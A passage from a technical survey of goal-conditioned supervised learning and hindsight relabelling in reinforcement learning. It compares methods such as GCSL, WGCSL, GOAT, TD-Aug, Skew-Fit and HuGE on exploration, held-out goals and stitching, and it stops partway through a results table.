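The most likely explanation for GCSL's success is that random behaviour already reaches a useful share of these goals. The initial 200 random rollouts on the four-room floor provide 245,000 relabelled examples, and reaching a position near the goal usually takes similar actions to reaching the goal itself. In the pushing task, the block and the hand start in the same corner, so random movements have a good chance of shifting the block. The labels are also exact, unlike those of ADEL's teacher. In word modification, by contrast, most random strings aren't valid expressions, and a nearly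 correct expression usually produces the wrong word.

This explanation is an inference, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure which goals random behaviour reached. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the data on this benchmark are close to uniform, which would support the explanation.

More recent results with GCSL support it. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, ran a version with continuous actions on two pairs of tasks. It finished an average of 0.037 from the goal on an open floor but 1.267 away on a floor with four rooms, where they report that it settled on a poor policy because it explored too little. Two random points on the 2.4-by-2.4 floor of their discrete four-room task are about 1.25 apart on average, so the agent may have done no better than standing still.

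The other two tasks used a robot arm. GCSL was the most accurate of four methods at moving the hand to a target, with an average error of 0.013. At pushing an object to a target, its error was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for the best method. Random movements put the hand in many places but seldom push an object to any given position.

These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of coverage. Walls also make it harder to generalise from one goal to its neighbours, because two nearby points can require different routes. In addition, this version of GCSL fits recorded actions by regression, which can average two good routes around a wall into a bad one.

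### When the labels also depend on success

ADEL's teacher knows the language from the start, whereas the agent in *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) must also learn to label its own rollouts. *HIGhER* combines hindsight replay with value learning, so it isn't relabelled imitation, but it shows how the coverage problem can also affect the labels.

The agent is in a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects and gets an instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". It earns a reward if it picks up a matching object. Whenever it succeeds, the algorithm stores the final state with the instruction, and an instruction generator learns from these pairs to produce an instruction for any final state. When the agent fails, the generator supplies an instruction that the rollout may have fulfilled instead, and the agent trains on the rollout again as a success at that instruction.

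Cideron and colleagues started using the generator after 1,000 successful episodes, when its accuracy was about 18%. The agent's success rate began to rise immediately and came close to that of an agent with perfect labels. Without relabelling, the same value-learning agent succeeded in about 10% of episodes even after five million steps.

The labels didn't have to be very accurate. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues took perfect labels and changed each attribute, such as colour or size, with 50% probability. The agent still performed 80% as well as with the original labels. Even with fewer than 1,000 training examples, the generator could also label combinations of attributes missing from its training data, so the labels weren't limited to instructions the agent had already fulfilled.

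But the generator can't learn until the agent has fulfilled some instructions. That was easy here because any pick-up ends the episode, and at the start of training about one in ten episodes that didn't time out was a success. At the success rates of random typing, the generator would have had no training data. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that the original hindsight replay can relabel a rollout without any earlier success. The agent did equally well in the end whether they used the generator from the first episode, after 1,000 successes or after 2,000.

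### Learning from the goal that the agent missed

Zhang and colleagues propose GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), a variant that uses each rollout for both the goal it reached and the commanded goal, which GCSL discards. If the agent was told to go to the kitchen and ended up at the window, the rollout is a positive example for the window and usually a negative one for the kitchen.

The method learns an estimate $F(s,a,g)$ of the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to somewhere near goal $g$. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. For relabelled goals, training moves the estimate for the recorded action towards 1, while a weaker term pulls the estimates for all actions towards 0. For commanded goals, training minimises

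$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(F(s_t,a_t,g),\; k(s_T,g)\big)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the commanded goal and $s_T$ is the state where the rollout ended. $H$ is the binary cross-entropy, which is smallest when its two arguments are equal. The discount $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives more weight to actions near the end. The function $k$ estimates whether two states are close together, so when the goal is the kitchen and the rollout ends far from it, the estimates for the actions taken go down. Once they are low enough, the agent tries other actions the next time the kitchen is the goal. It explores this way instead of adding random actions.

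$L_o$ averages over commanded goals, so unlike GCSL's objective, it gives the kitchen weight even if no rollout has ended there. However, a failure shows only that certain actions didn't work, not which ones would have. Ruling out actions is practical when there are five actions per step and many routes to the goal, but it would help little in the one-string typing task, where almost every attempt fails.

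The agent also has to learn $k$ without being told any distances. It treats two states as close if they occur within about five steps in the same rollout, and as distant if they are further apart or come from different rollouts. If the agent has never visited the kitchen, $k$ has no examples from there and has to generalise from other places. This may work when states are coordinates, but Zhang and colleagues found that $k$ can confuse unrelated places that look alike, especially when the agent uses a laser scanner.

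The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs in five tasks with discrete actions. Lower is better, and distances are comparable only within a row.

| Task | GCSL | Hindsight replay | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Floor with a round obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.152 |
| Four rooms | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.495 |
| Navigation by laser scanner (position) | 0.435 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
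| Pushing (position of the puck) | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.078 |

Negative feedback helped most in the pushing task, where the arm first has to find the puck. GCSL-NF didn't solve the four-room task, where it still missed by about a fifth of the floor's width. The comparison with hindsight replay is less informative because that agent explored at random on only one step in 1,000, and its reward was based on straight-line distance, which is misleading around walls.

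Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on the floor with the obstacle that is similar to ADEL's test with $\lambda = 0$. They removed the initial random rollouts and trained one agent on relabelled goals only, one on commanded goals only, and one on both. The first agent got stuck, the second improved slowly, and the third did best. The first had a worse start than a random agent because it always took the action its untrained network rated highest. Random actions give relabelling a variety of outcomes to learn from, but random initial parameters alone do not.

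A biased start had a similar effect. On the open floor, Zhang and colleagues first trained each policy for ten updates to move right, whatever the goal. GCSL never recovered, because moving right produced rollouts that ended on the right, which then became successful examples of moving right. GCSL-NF performed almost as well as it did without the bias, because its failures on other goals counted against always moving right.

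Their closest test of unfamiliar intents used the four-room floor. For 20,000 episodes, all the commanded goals were in one room. The goals then switched without warning to the diagonally opposite room, two doorways away, while the agents kept their policies and data. Every method got worse at the switch, but GCSL-NF returned to its previous accuracy. GCSL was the weakest method both before and after the switch, so the unfamiliar goals can't explain all of its difficulty.

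Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation, mostly on simple navigation tasks, and drew commands uniformly instead of choosing goals at the edge of what the agent could do. They also point out that negative feedback doesn't show why an attempt failed. The method counts a failure against the agent's actions even if the goal was impossible or a disturbance pushed the agent off course.

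## Experiments on fixed data with held-out goals

When Zhang and colleagues switched the goals to another room, their agents could recover by exploring the new room and collecting more rollouts. With a fixed dataset, the agent trains only on rollouts that an earlier policy collected, so a goal that is missing at the start stays missing. If the agent reaches that goal anyway, the learner must have generalised from rollouts labelled with other goals. Researchers can also use fixed data to compare learners on the same rollouts, as with the table and the linear rule.

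### Training on random rollouts alone

In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained policies only on relabelled random rollouts. They used the five GCSL tasks, with 1,000 rollouts for the four-room floor, 2,000 each for the door and Lunar Lander, and 10,000 each for pushing and the claw. The table compares the policies' success rates with GCSL's published scores after the same number of steps. Most of GCSL's data came from its own improving policy.

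| Task | Random rollouts only | GCSL |
|---|---|---|
| Door | 95.8% | 28.0% |
| Pushing | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Four rooms | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| Claw | 14.8% | 28.0% |
| Average | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Emmons and colleagues conclude that training on fixed random data appears to suffice for these tasks. However, the average depends heavily on the door task, and GCSL did better on the other four by about 12 points on average. The scores also come from separate implementations, so network size and tuning may explain part of the difference. Still, 63% on the four-room floor is high for an agent trained only on random movement, which supports the view that random behaviour covers a useful share of the goals in this benchmark.

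Random data were far less useful when the intents were returns. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, Emmons and colleagues requested a return of 40 from policies trained on random data, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The policies averaged 3.8. A value-learning method averaged 10.1 on the same data, so the data could support slightly better policies than imitation produced. With datasets that included expert rollouts, the same kind of policy averaged 100.

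### Giving better examples more weight

Random rollouts tend to wander, and relabelled imitation copies a detour as readily as a direct route. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, show this on an open floor, where GCSL learned roundabout paths from random data. Their method, weighted GCSL (WGCSL), multiplies the loss for each example by

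$$w_{t,i} = \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \exp(A)\, \epsilon(A), \qquad A = r + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, g) - V(s_t, g)$$

Here $g$ is the place the rollout reached at time $i$, and $V(s,g)$ is a learned estimate of the future reward from state $s$ under goal $g$. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the recorded step was than what the policy would usually do.

The factor $\gamma^{i-t}$ gives more weight to goals that the rollout reached soon after the action. The exponential, capped at 10, gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. The last factor, $\epsilon(A)$, is 1 if the advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 otherwise. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of examples get full weight. This also helps keep the policy from averaging the actions of different routes. If two actions have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 and fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the better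 one gets 54 times the weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weighted policy is at least as good as plain relabelled imitation. The guarantee applies only to combinations of state and goal that occur in the relabelled data, so it covers poor routes but not missing intents. The weighting also wouldn't help much when rollouts succeed by luck. At the doorway with a wide and a slippery way, every example labelled "kitchen" comes from a rollout that got through. The method estimates $A$ from the recorded next state, so if both ways lead to the same place, the slippery one looks just as good.

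The experiments compare random data with data from a trained policy plus some noise. The table gives the average return for three robot-arm tasks, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal.

| Task | GCSL, random data | WGCSL, random data | GCSL, expert data | WGCSL, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a target | 38.3 | 46.5 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Pushing an object to a target | 5.0 | 11.5 | 28.6 | 39.1 |
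| Picking up an object | 3.1 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 34.4 |

For moving the hand, random data with good weights were as useful as expert data. Yang and colleagues suggest that random data may even cover more goals in some of the reaching tasks. For pushing and picking up objects, the weights more than doubled the return on random data, but that return was still less than a third of what the same method achieved with expert data. As in Zhang and colleagues' pushing task, random movements provide few useful examples, and weighting can't add more.

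Relabelling mattered a great deal. Without it, the policy imitated the random data under the original commanded goals, and its return for moving the hand was only 0.8.

### Removing goals on purpose

Random data leave out some goals by accident, which makes it hard to say which test goals are unfamiliar. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, removed goals deliberately. (Rui Yang is the first author of both this paper and the one on WGCSL.)

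The researchers collected rollouts from a policy trained by hindsight replay, adding noise to its actions and replacing 30% of them with random ones. For every task except one with a robot hand, they then discarded all rollouts that achieved a goal in the held-out region. In one pushing task, they kept only rollouts in which the object stayed on the right side of the table. In other tasks, they held out distant or high positions. For the robot hand, they kept all the data and tested on a wider range of goals.

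The pushing task then has four tests. In the familiar one, the object's start and the goal are both on the right. The second keeps the familiar start but puts the goal on the left, which is new. The third has a familiar goal on the right, but the object starts on the left, where no recorded object has been. In the fourth, the start and the goal are both on the left. Altogether the benchmark has 9 familiar tests and 17 unfamiliar ones, each with 200 random goals and five training runs.

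### A bound for unseen goals

Yang and colleagues accompany the benchmark with a theorem about how far a policy can fall short of an expert on test pairs of starting state and goal. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat\varepsilon + \varepsilon_E + d_1(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{S}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\,\right]$$

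Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the imitation error on the training examples. The term $\varepsilon_E$ is the difference between the behaviour that the policy imitates and the expert's, also on training pairs. The distance $d_1$ between the test distribution $\mathcal{T}$ and the training distribution $\mathcal{S}$ is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of pairs. In the last term, $m$ is the number of examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The theorem also assumes that the expert's rule stays the same in training and testing.

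The bound separates the possible causes of failure, but it isn't informative for goals that are completely missing from the training data. If no training pair has a held-out goal, $d_1$ is at its maximum of 2. With $\gamma = 0.98$, as in the experiments, $d_1$ is multiplied by $5{,}000\,R_{\max}$, so this term alone contributes $10{,}000\,R_{\max}$, even though the shortfall can't exceed $50\,R_{\max}$.

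The distance $d_1$ also ignores how similar two goals are, so a goal one centimetre inside the held-out region counts as much as one at the far end of the table. The bound depends on the number of candidate policies, but not on what they do outside the data. So if an agent reaches unseen goals, the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Reweighting by inverse density

Yang and colleagues use the bound to argue for giving rare training pairs more weight. They prove that a uniform training distribution has the smallest worst-case $d_1$ over all test distributions whose density stays below some limit. Weighting each example by the inverse of its density makes the training distribution uniform.

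On the 100-step line, 10,000 random rollouts include about 800 that finish at 0 and about one that finishes at +36. Inverse-density weights would make these two goals count equally. If no rollout finished at +40, that goal would have no examples to weight. Reweighting can therefore produce a uniform distribution only if the data already cover everything. Even then, the worst-case $d_1$ is 1.8 if the test may be limited to a tenth of all pairs.

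Their method, Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL (GOAT), takes a milder approach. It trains five value networks and treats their disagreement as a sign that an example is rare, because density is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions. The weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so a rare example counts at most twice as much as a common one. GOAT combines this weight with two of WGCSL's weights, the exponential and the threshold. The results below also include an optional change to the value loss that biases the value estimates downward.

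Yang and colleagues found that the new weight favours examples with larger training errors and goals further from the current state. Held-out goals also tend to be far away, which may explain the benefit better than the theorem does.

### Success on held-out goals

| Test | GCSL | WGCSL | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, right to right (familiar) | 82.1% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| Push, right to left | 40.1% | 63.3% | 75.6% |
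| Push, left to right | 38.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| Push, left to left | 35.4% | 47.7% | 75.6% |
| Average of 9 familiar tests | 62.3% | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Average of 17 unfamiliar tests | 28.8% | 62.1% | 70.9% |

GCSL lost more than half of its success rate on the unfamiliar tests, while GOAT, trained on the same rollouts, lost about a fifth. The rollouts therefore contained enough information to reach many of the held-out goals, but GCSL, which is plain relabelled imitation, didn't use it.

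Yang and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Imitation under the original goals succeeded on 21.7% of unfamiliar tests, and relabelling raised this to 28.8%. The exponential advantage weight added 24.3 percentage points, the largest gain. The threshold and the averaging of several value networks added a combined 10.3. The weight for rare examples added 4.5, and the change to the value loss added 3.0.

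Most of the improvement on unseen goals thus came from choosing better actions to imitate, and little from balancing the goals. Imitating poor actions seems to be connected to poor generalisation here, because a network that fits random actions along with purposeful ones has a less regular rule to extend to new goals. This dataset had many random actions to filter out, so the gain might be smaller with cleaner data.

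Performance on familiar goals, those from the dataset, was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. When Yang and colleagues changed how GOAT estimates the advantage, replacing its estimate of action values with an estimate of state values, the average fell from 90.3% to 87.8% on familiar goals and from 67.9% to 51.4% on unfamiliar ones. Both comparisons leave out the change to the value loss.

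Some held-out goals remained difficult. When the arm had to slide an object to a distant target, GOAT succeeded 25.1% of the time and GCSL never did. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the rarity weight separately for each group of tasks and report that the best setting was unstable. It would be hard to choose without testing on the held-out goals.

In a smaller experiment, a point moves on a plane, with training goals mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The tests use full circles of radius 10 and 20. A single rule, moving straight towards the goal, works for every goal, much like the linear rule on the 100-step line. After training on 50 noisy rollouts, GCSL reached 98% of the goals on the smaller circle but only 33% on the larger one, while GOAT reached 100% and 92%. GCSL's network generalised to new directions, but much less reliably to new distances.

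### New pairings of familiar states and goals

The goals in these tests lie outside the recorded region. In compositional generalisation, both the state and the goal are in the data, but no single rollout connects them. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) restates a formal definition from *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*.

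Suppose several policies $\beta_j$ collected the data. The mixture policy $\beta$ chooses again at every state, taking each action as often as the collectors together took it there. This averages over collectors in the same way that Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis averages over commands.

Let $M^{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)$ be the distribution of states that an agent visits after $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. This distribution gives the next state a weight of $1-\gamma$, and each later step $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. If $R(s,g)$ is the trained policy's success rate at reaching $g$ from $s$, there are two averages to compare:

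$$R_{\text{familiar}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; \beta_j \sim p(\beta_j \mid s),\; g \sim M^{\beta_j}(\cdot \mid s)}\,[R(s,g)]$$

$$R_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; g \sim M^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s)}\,[R(s,g)]$$

Here $s$ is a state from the dataset, and $p(\beta_j \mid s)$ is collector $\beta_j$'s share of the visits to $s$. The first average uses goals that a single collector would reach from $s$, while the second uses goals that an agent could reach by switching between collectors on the way.

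For example, a dataset might contain two rollouts. In the first, a collector walks from the window through the hall and a corridor to the study and stays there. In the second, another collector walks from the bedroom through the same hall and corridor to the kitchen and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the futures from the window are as follows.

| Future state | First collector | Mixture policy |
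|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Study | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.405 |

Relabelled imitation never trains the policy on the goal "kitchen" at the window, because the rollout from the window ended in the study. A policy could succeed at every familiar goal from the window and still fail on the goals that make up about 40% of the second average. If neither rollout had reached the kitchen, the kitchen's probability would be zero in both columns, and going there would be a missing intent, which this definition excludes.

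A policy may also pass such a test for the wrong reason. The only action in the data at the window is to enter the hall. If the policy ignores the unfamiliar request and copies that action, it reaches the hall, where the data do include a route to the kitchen. If the data also contained a third rollout, from the window to a balcony, the same policy would go to the balcony half the time, because it would still ignore the request and copy the actions in the data.

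Emmons and colleagues reported earlier evidence that imitation can stitch rollouts together. They tested a four-legged robot in mazes that were supposed to require stitching. Imitation with the goal as input scored 53.5 on average, compared with 50.6 for the best value-learning method. But imitating only the successful rollouts, with no goal as input, scored 41.4. The data must therefore have contained many complete routes to the goal, so the mazes weren't a strict test of stitching.

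### Imagining goals from other rollouts

Lawson and colleagues used stricter tests from OGBench, a benchmark for goal-conditioned learning from fixed data. In its maze tasks for stitching, each training rollout covers at most four cells, while test routes can cross the whole maze. Their method, TD-Aug, adds training examples that pair a recorded action with an imaginary goal.

The imaginary goals come from a geometric horizon model, which takes a state and an action and generates a possible future state. The basic version's training target is the next recorded state with weight $1-\gamma$ and, with weight $\gamma$, a state that the model itself generates from the next recorded state and action.

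In the example, the model first learns that the corridor leads to the study or the kitchen, depending on the action there. Both collectors made the same move from the hall to the corridor, so the model learns that this move leads to each room half the time. It then uses this to update its predictions at the window, where it sometimes generates "kitchen" as a future of entering the hall, but never of going to the balcony. The policy trains on these pairs of actions and generated futures, and learns to enter the hall when the request is the kitchen.

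Learning from the model's own output becomes difficult over long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.998$, which TD-Aug uses for the mazes, only 0.2% of the weight falls on the recorded next state. Lawson and colleagues therefore also use states from further along the same recording as targets, and use the model to continue from those states. With a discount of 0.99, for instance, these extra targets would make up about 20% of the weight. This adds some bias because the states come from a single collector rather than the mixture.

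Half of the goals in policy training were imaginary and half came from ordinary relabelling. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Tests | Imitation | Imitation with TD-Aug | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes, state as coordinates | 31% | 79% | 58% |
| Two mazes, state as images | 29% | 56% | 69% |
| Three object-manipulation tasks | 13% | 52% | 29% |

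A control experiment supports the explanation. When the model generated only futures from within single rollouts, average success in the first four mazes was 37%. More goals of the familiar kind therefore made little difference, and most of the gain came from the new pairings. In the largest maze, success rose from 0% to 54%, although the standard deviation between runs was 17 points.

For the manipulation tasks, Lawson and colleagues built a dataset in which each recording contains one small task, such as moving a cube or pressing a button, while the tests require several tasks in a row. Imitation succeeded 44% of the time when trained on the benchmark's original, longer recordings and 13% when trained on the short ones. With TD-Aug, the success rate on the short recordings rose above 44%.

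The best competing method outperformed TD-Aug when the states were images. Lawson and colleagues leave open how to scale the model to robots that rely on camera images and see only part of their surroundings. The method also needs recorded behaviour that overlaps. It can combine a route to the corridor with a route from the corridor to the kitchen, but it isn't designed to find a kitchen that no collector visited.

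### Extrapolating from one demonstration to another

To reach goals outside its data, a learner needs a rule that still applies there. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) learn such a rule from the differences between demonstrations. They distinguish reaching goals outside the data from stitching.

Given a new combination of camera images, robot position and goal, the policy retrieves a similar moment, called the anchor, from the demonstrations. A pretrained vision network turns the images into features. The policy then uses the anchor's features $z^\dagger$ and the difference $\delta$ between the new situation and the anchor.

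Suppose the demonstrations place a cup at positions from 0 to 10 cm along a shelf, and the request is for 13 cm. No demonstration has this goal. But the policy can take 8 cm as its anchor and a difference of 5 cm, which also occurs between the demonstrations for 3 and 8 cm. The new request is now a new combination of two familiar parts. A request for 25 cm is different. Its smallest distance from any anchor is 15 cm, while no two demonstrations are more than 10 cm apart, so the difference itself is unfamiliar. (The numbers are invented.)

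The policy generates a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and moving it along a learned velocity, so that it can represent several good ways to do a task without averaging them. For each coordinate $k$ of the action sequence, the velocity has the form

$$v_k = \langle f_k(\delta),\; g_k(z^\dagger) \rangle$$

where $f_k$ and $g_k$ are learned functions that each produce a short list of numbers. (Both also depend on how far the noise has moved.) This bilinear form limits how the anchor and the difference can interact, which is what allows the policy to extrapolate.

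Jung and colleagues prove that the error in the action distribution at unseen goals is at most a constant times the training error. The theorem assumes that the true velocity has this bilinear form, that the differences at test time resemble those in training, and that several technical conditions hold. It avoids the distance term that makes GOAT's bound uninformative, but only by assuming that the same relationship holds outside the data. An obstacle at 12 cm on the shelf that affected none of the demonstrations could easily make that assumption false.

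On five simulated manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded at 79% of unseen goals, 2.63 times the rate of a comparable policy without the anchor (about 30%) and 1.36 times the rate of the best competing method for extrapolation (about 58%). Success on familiar goals stayed about the same. On two tasks with real robots, it outperformed the comparable policy by an average of 32 percentage points.

The theory also suggests a check before deployment. The policy is less likely to be reliable on a request if the difference between the request and its anchor lies far from the differences in training. This check would also be useful for hindsight-trained agents, since it identifies risky requests without trying them.

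These policies learned from expert demonstrations, with goals given in a compact numerical form such as an object's position. Random rollouts would provide weaker anchors, because their actions often have little to do with the goals they happen to reach. The results show that the right structure can extend good behaviour to new goals, but not that it can extract good behaviour from random rollouts.

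### What the policy does instead

A policy that fails on an unfamiliar request may fall back on behaviour that is common in the data, as return-conditioned policies did around the wall in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, or it may competently pursue a different goal. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

The fixed-data experiments provide some evidence for fallback behaviour. Emmons and colleagues trained a walking robot on rollouts from one mediocre policy and one expert, then requested a range of returns. A request for 100 produced a return of 70, and a request for 110 produced 105. The achieved returns matched one of the two skill levels in the data, with nothing in between. In the point-on-a-plane experiment, a cautious value-learning agent trained on clean expert data stayed in the upper half, where its data were, when its goal was in the lower half.

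The best evidence of agents competently pursuing another goal comes from a different kind of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with another object. Each test maze contained two objects, often neither of them the training goal. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first.

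The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used a chess-style rating system to give each object a score for each agent, then checked the scores on pairs left out of the fit. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of cases. Agents that ran into objects by accident wouldn't have shown such stable preferences.

Agents generally followed shape more than colour, and what they learned to seek in the first training stage still influenced their preferences after the second. If the two training goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

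These agents learned from rewards and received no intent as input. The researchers changed the objects in the environment instead. So the experiments don't show that relabelled imitation leads to the same result. But they make it plausible that a policy that navigates well could respond to an unfamiliar request by going efficiently to the wrong place, particularly if the request shares a feature with a familiar one.

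Hindsight labels would make it easy to check how a policy fails on unfamiliar goals. The trainer could command a set of these goals from several starting points and record where each attempt ends. If most attempts from the same start end in the same place whatever the goal, the policy is following a default. If attempts at one goal reach the same wrong goal from different starts, while attempts at other goals end elsewhere, the policy has probably confused that goal with a familiar one. Collecting more rollouts like the old ones is unlikely to help with a default, but examples that separate the two confused goals might help with the confusion.

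## Experiments that change which rollouts are collected

An agent that answers unfamiliar requests with a default behaviour will mostly collect more examples of that default. Researchers have tried to break this cycle by commanding different goals, asking people where the agent should explore, and supplying demonstrations, all of which can add behaviour that the data lacked. Other methods train the policy on more goals per rollout without changing how rollouts are collected. These methods only reuse behaviour the agent has already produced, although a policy that improves this way may then collect better rollouts.

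Of the methods below, only HuGE learns its policy purely by relabelled imitation. The others estimate values or use rewards, so their results don't show that imitation would benefit equally.

### Commanding rare goals more often

GCSL samples the agent's goals from a known distribution. If goals are camera images, nobody can write that distribution down, because most arrangements of pixels aren't images a camera could produce. The agent can instead use states it has already reached as goals. But if it picks them in proportion to how often it reached them, it will mostly practise what it already does.

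Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, give rare states more weight. Their algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Draw goals from a model $q_t$, attempt them, and record the states that the agent reaches.
2. Give each recorded state $s$ the weight $q_t(s)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0.
3. Resample the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit the next model $q_{t+1}$ to the result.

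With $\alpha = 0$ the weights have no effect. With $\alpha = -1$ and an accurate model, they cancel differences in frequency, so a state the agent reached once counts as much as one it reached 800 times.

On the 100-step line, an agent that drew its next 10,000 commands in proportion to how often its random rollouts finished at each position would command +36 about once. With $\alpha = -1$, it would issue about 260 commands for each of the 38 or so positions it had reached. If it also took its last ten steps at random, the attempts at +36 would yield about ten examples of +40. The random steps produce the new behaviour, and the weights only make the agent take those steps where they are likely to lead somewhere new.

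Pong and colleagues derive the method from the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the state $S$ that the agent reaches:

$$I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

$H(G)$ is the entropy of the commanded goals, and it is high when they are varied. $H(G \mid S)$ is low when the goal can be inferred from the final state. If an agent wanders everywhere regardless of the command, the mutual information between goal and final state is zero, because the final state doesn't depend on the goal. Skew-Fit raises $H(G)$, while an ordinary goal-reaching algorithm lowers $H(G \mid S)$.

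Pong and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, the commands converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states. They assume the agent has some chance of reaching every valid state in every round, similar to the coverage conditions in the proofs about relabelled imitation. They also assume the reached states are at least as varied as the commands, which rules out a policy that ignores its commands and stays put.

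In the experiments, Skew-Fit helped most where other agents kept setting themselves easy goals. When a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to reach any position in a labyrinth, only Skew-Fit made significant progress, because the other goal-setting methods mainly chose goals near the start. In a task with a ball, agents trained with most of the other methods picked up the ball at a nearly constant rate throughout training. The agent trained with Skew-Fit picked it up by chance a few times and then began to practise picking it up.

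A real robot arm also learned to open a door from camera images, without a reward for doing so. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. The same learner without Skew-Fit began to open it only after five hours.

Skew-Fit does not require knowing what users will request, but it depends on the policy reaching new states by chance. If the arm had never moved the door, there would have been no image of an open door to weight more heavily.

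### Commanding one difficult goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, did almost the opposite by commanding the same difficult goal, which the agent had never reached, in every rollout. In three of their four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze.

Random behaviour never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. Its chance of success in any one episode of an arm task is therefore probably below 1 in 200,000. Yet the trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

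The learner was contrastive reinforcement learning, which gives each combination of state, action and possible future state $s_f$ a score

$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are networks that each output a list of features. Training raises the score if $s_f$ came later in the same rollout and lowers it if $s_f$ came from elsewhere in the data. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal, and it practises on many goals even though the agent collects data under only one.

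Liu and colleagues initially expected commanding a single goal to fail, since the scores for a goal that no rollout has reached should be meaningless. But the networks can compute features for any state, even an unfamiliar one. A plausible explanation is that the agent heads for states whose features suggest that they lead to the goal, and that each failed attempt corrects those features and so changes the next attempt. The features do seem to matter, because commanding a single goal stopped working when the researchers replaced the product of $\phi$ and $\psi$ with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. They couldn't explain exactly how the features drive exploration.

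Before their first success, the agents learned to move the hand, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. They also did better than agents that used the same learner but practised on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

The same strategy rarely worked with other learners. An agent that combined hindsight replay with a standard value-learning method hardly ever reached the goal, even though it was rewarded for getting close. A hard command widens the achieved distribution only if it leads the learner to new states. When Liu and colleagues commanded an impossible goal in a maze, the agent seemed to head towards it, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored.

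The method requires someone to provide the desired final state, but they don't need to know how to reach it. Eysenbach and colleagues' analysis of merged policies also supports commanding a single outcome if no other outcome matters, though the analysis assumes that the agent sometimes achieves that outcome.

### Asking people which state is closer

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, tested whether better exploration can rescue relabelled imitation. Their method is Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). A person sees two states that the agent has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. From these comparisons, a network learns an estimate $f(s,g)$ of the distance from state $s$ to goal $g$. The agent then chooses a state to return to, called a breadcrumb, with probability

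$$p(s \mid g) \propto \exp(-\alpha f(s,g))$$

where $\alpha$, unrelated to the one in Skew-Fit, controls how strongly the choice favours states that seem close. The agent uses its current policy to go to the breadcrumb, acts at random from there, and adds the rollout to its data. The policy learns from these rollouts exactly as in GCSL. The comparisons never enter its training loss, so a wrong answer can send the agent to an unhelpful place but can't teach it that a bad action was good.

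With this procedure, the agent would need about 300 attempts on average to type one particular string of ten characters, instead of $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. A person who knew the string could prefer attempts with a longer correct beginning. The agent would retype the best beginning so far and add a random character, which would have a 1 in 30 chance of being right.

The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs, on a different scale for each task. For these tests, a program made the comparisons using a hand-written measure of progress. The last column shows PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method from earlier comparisons, trained with the same measure as its reward.

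| Task | GCSL | HuGE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
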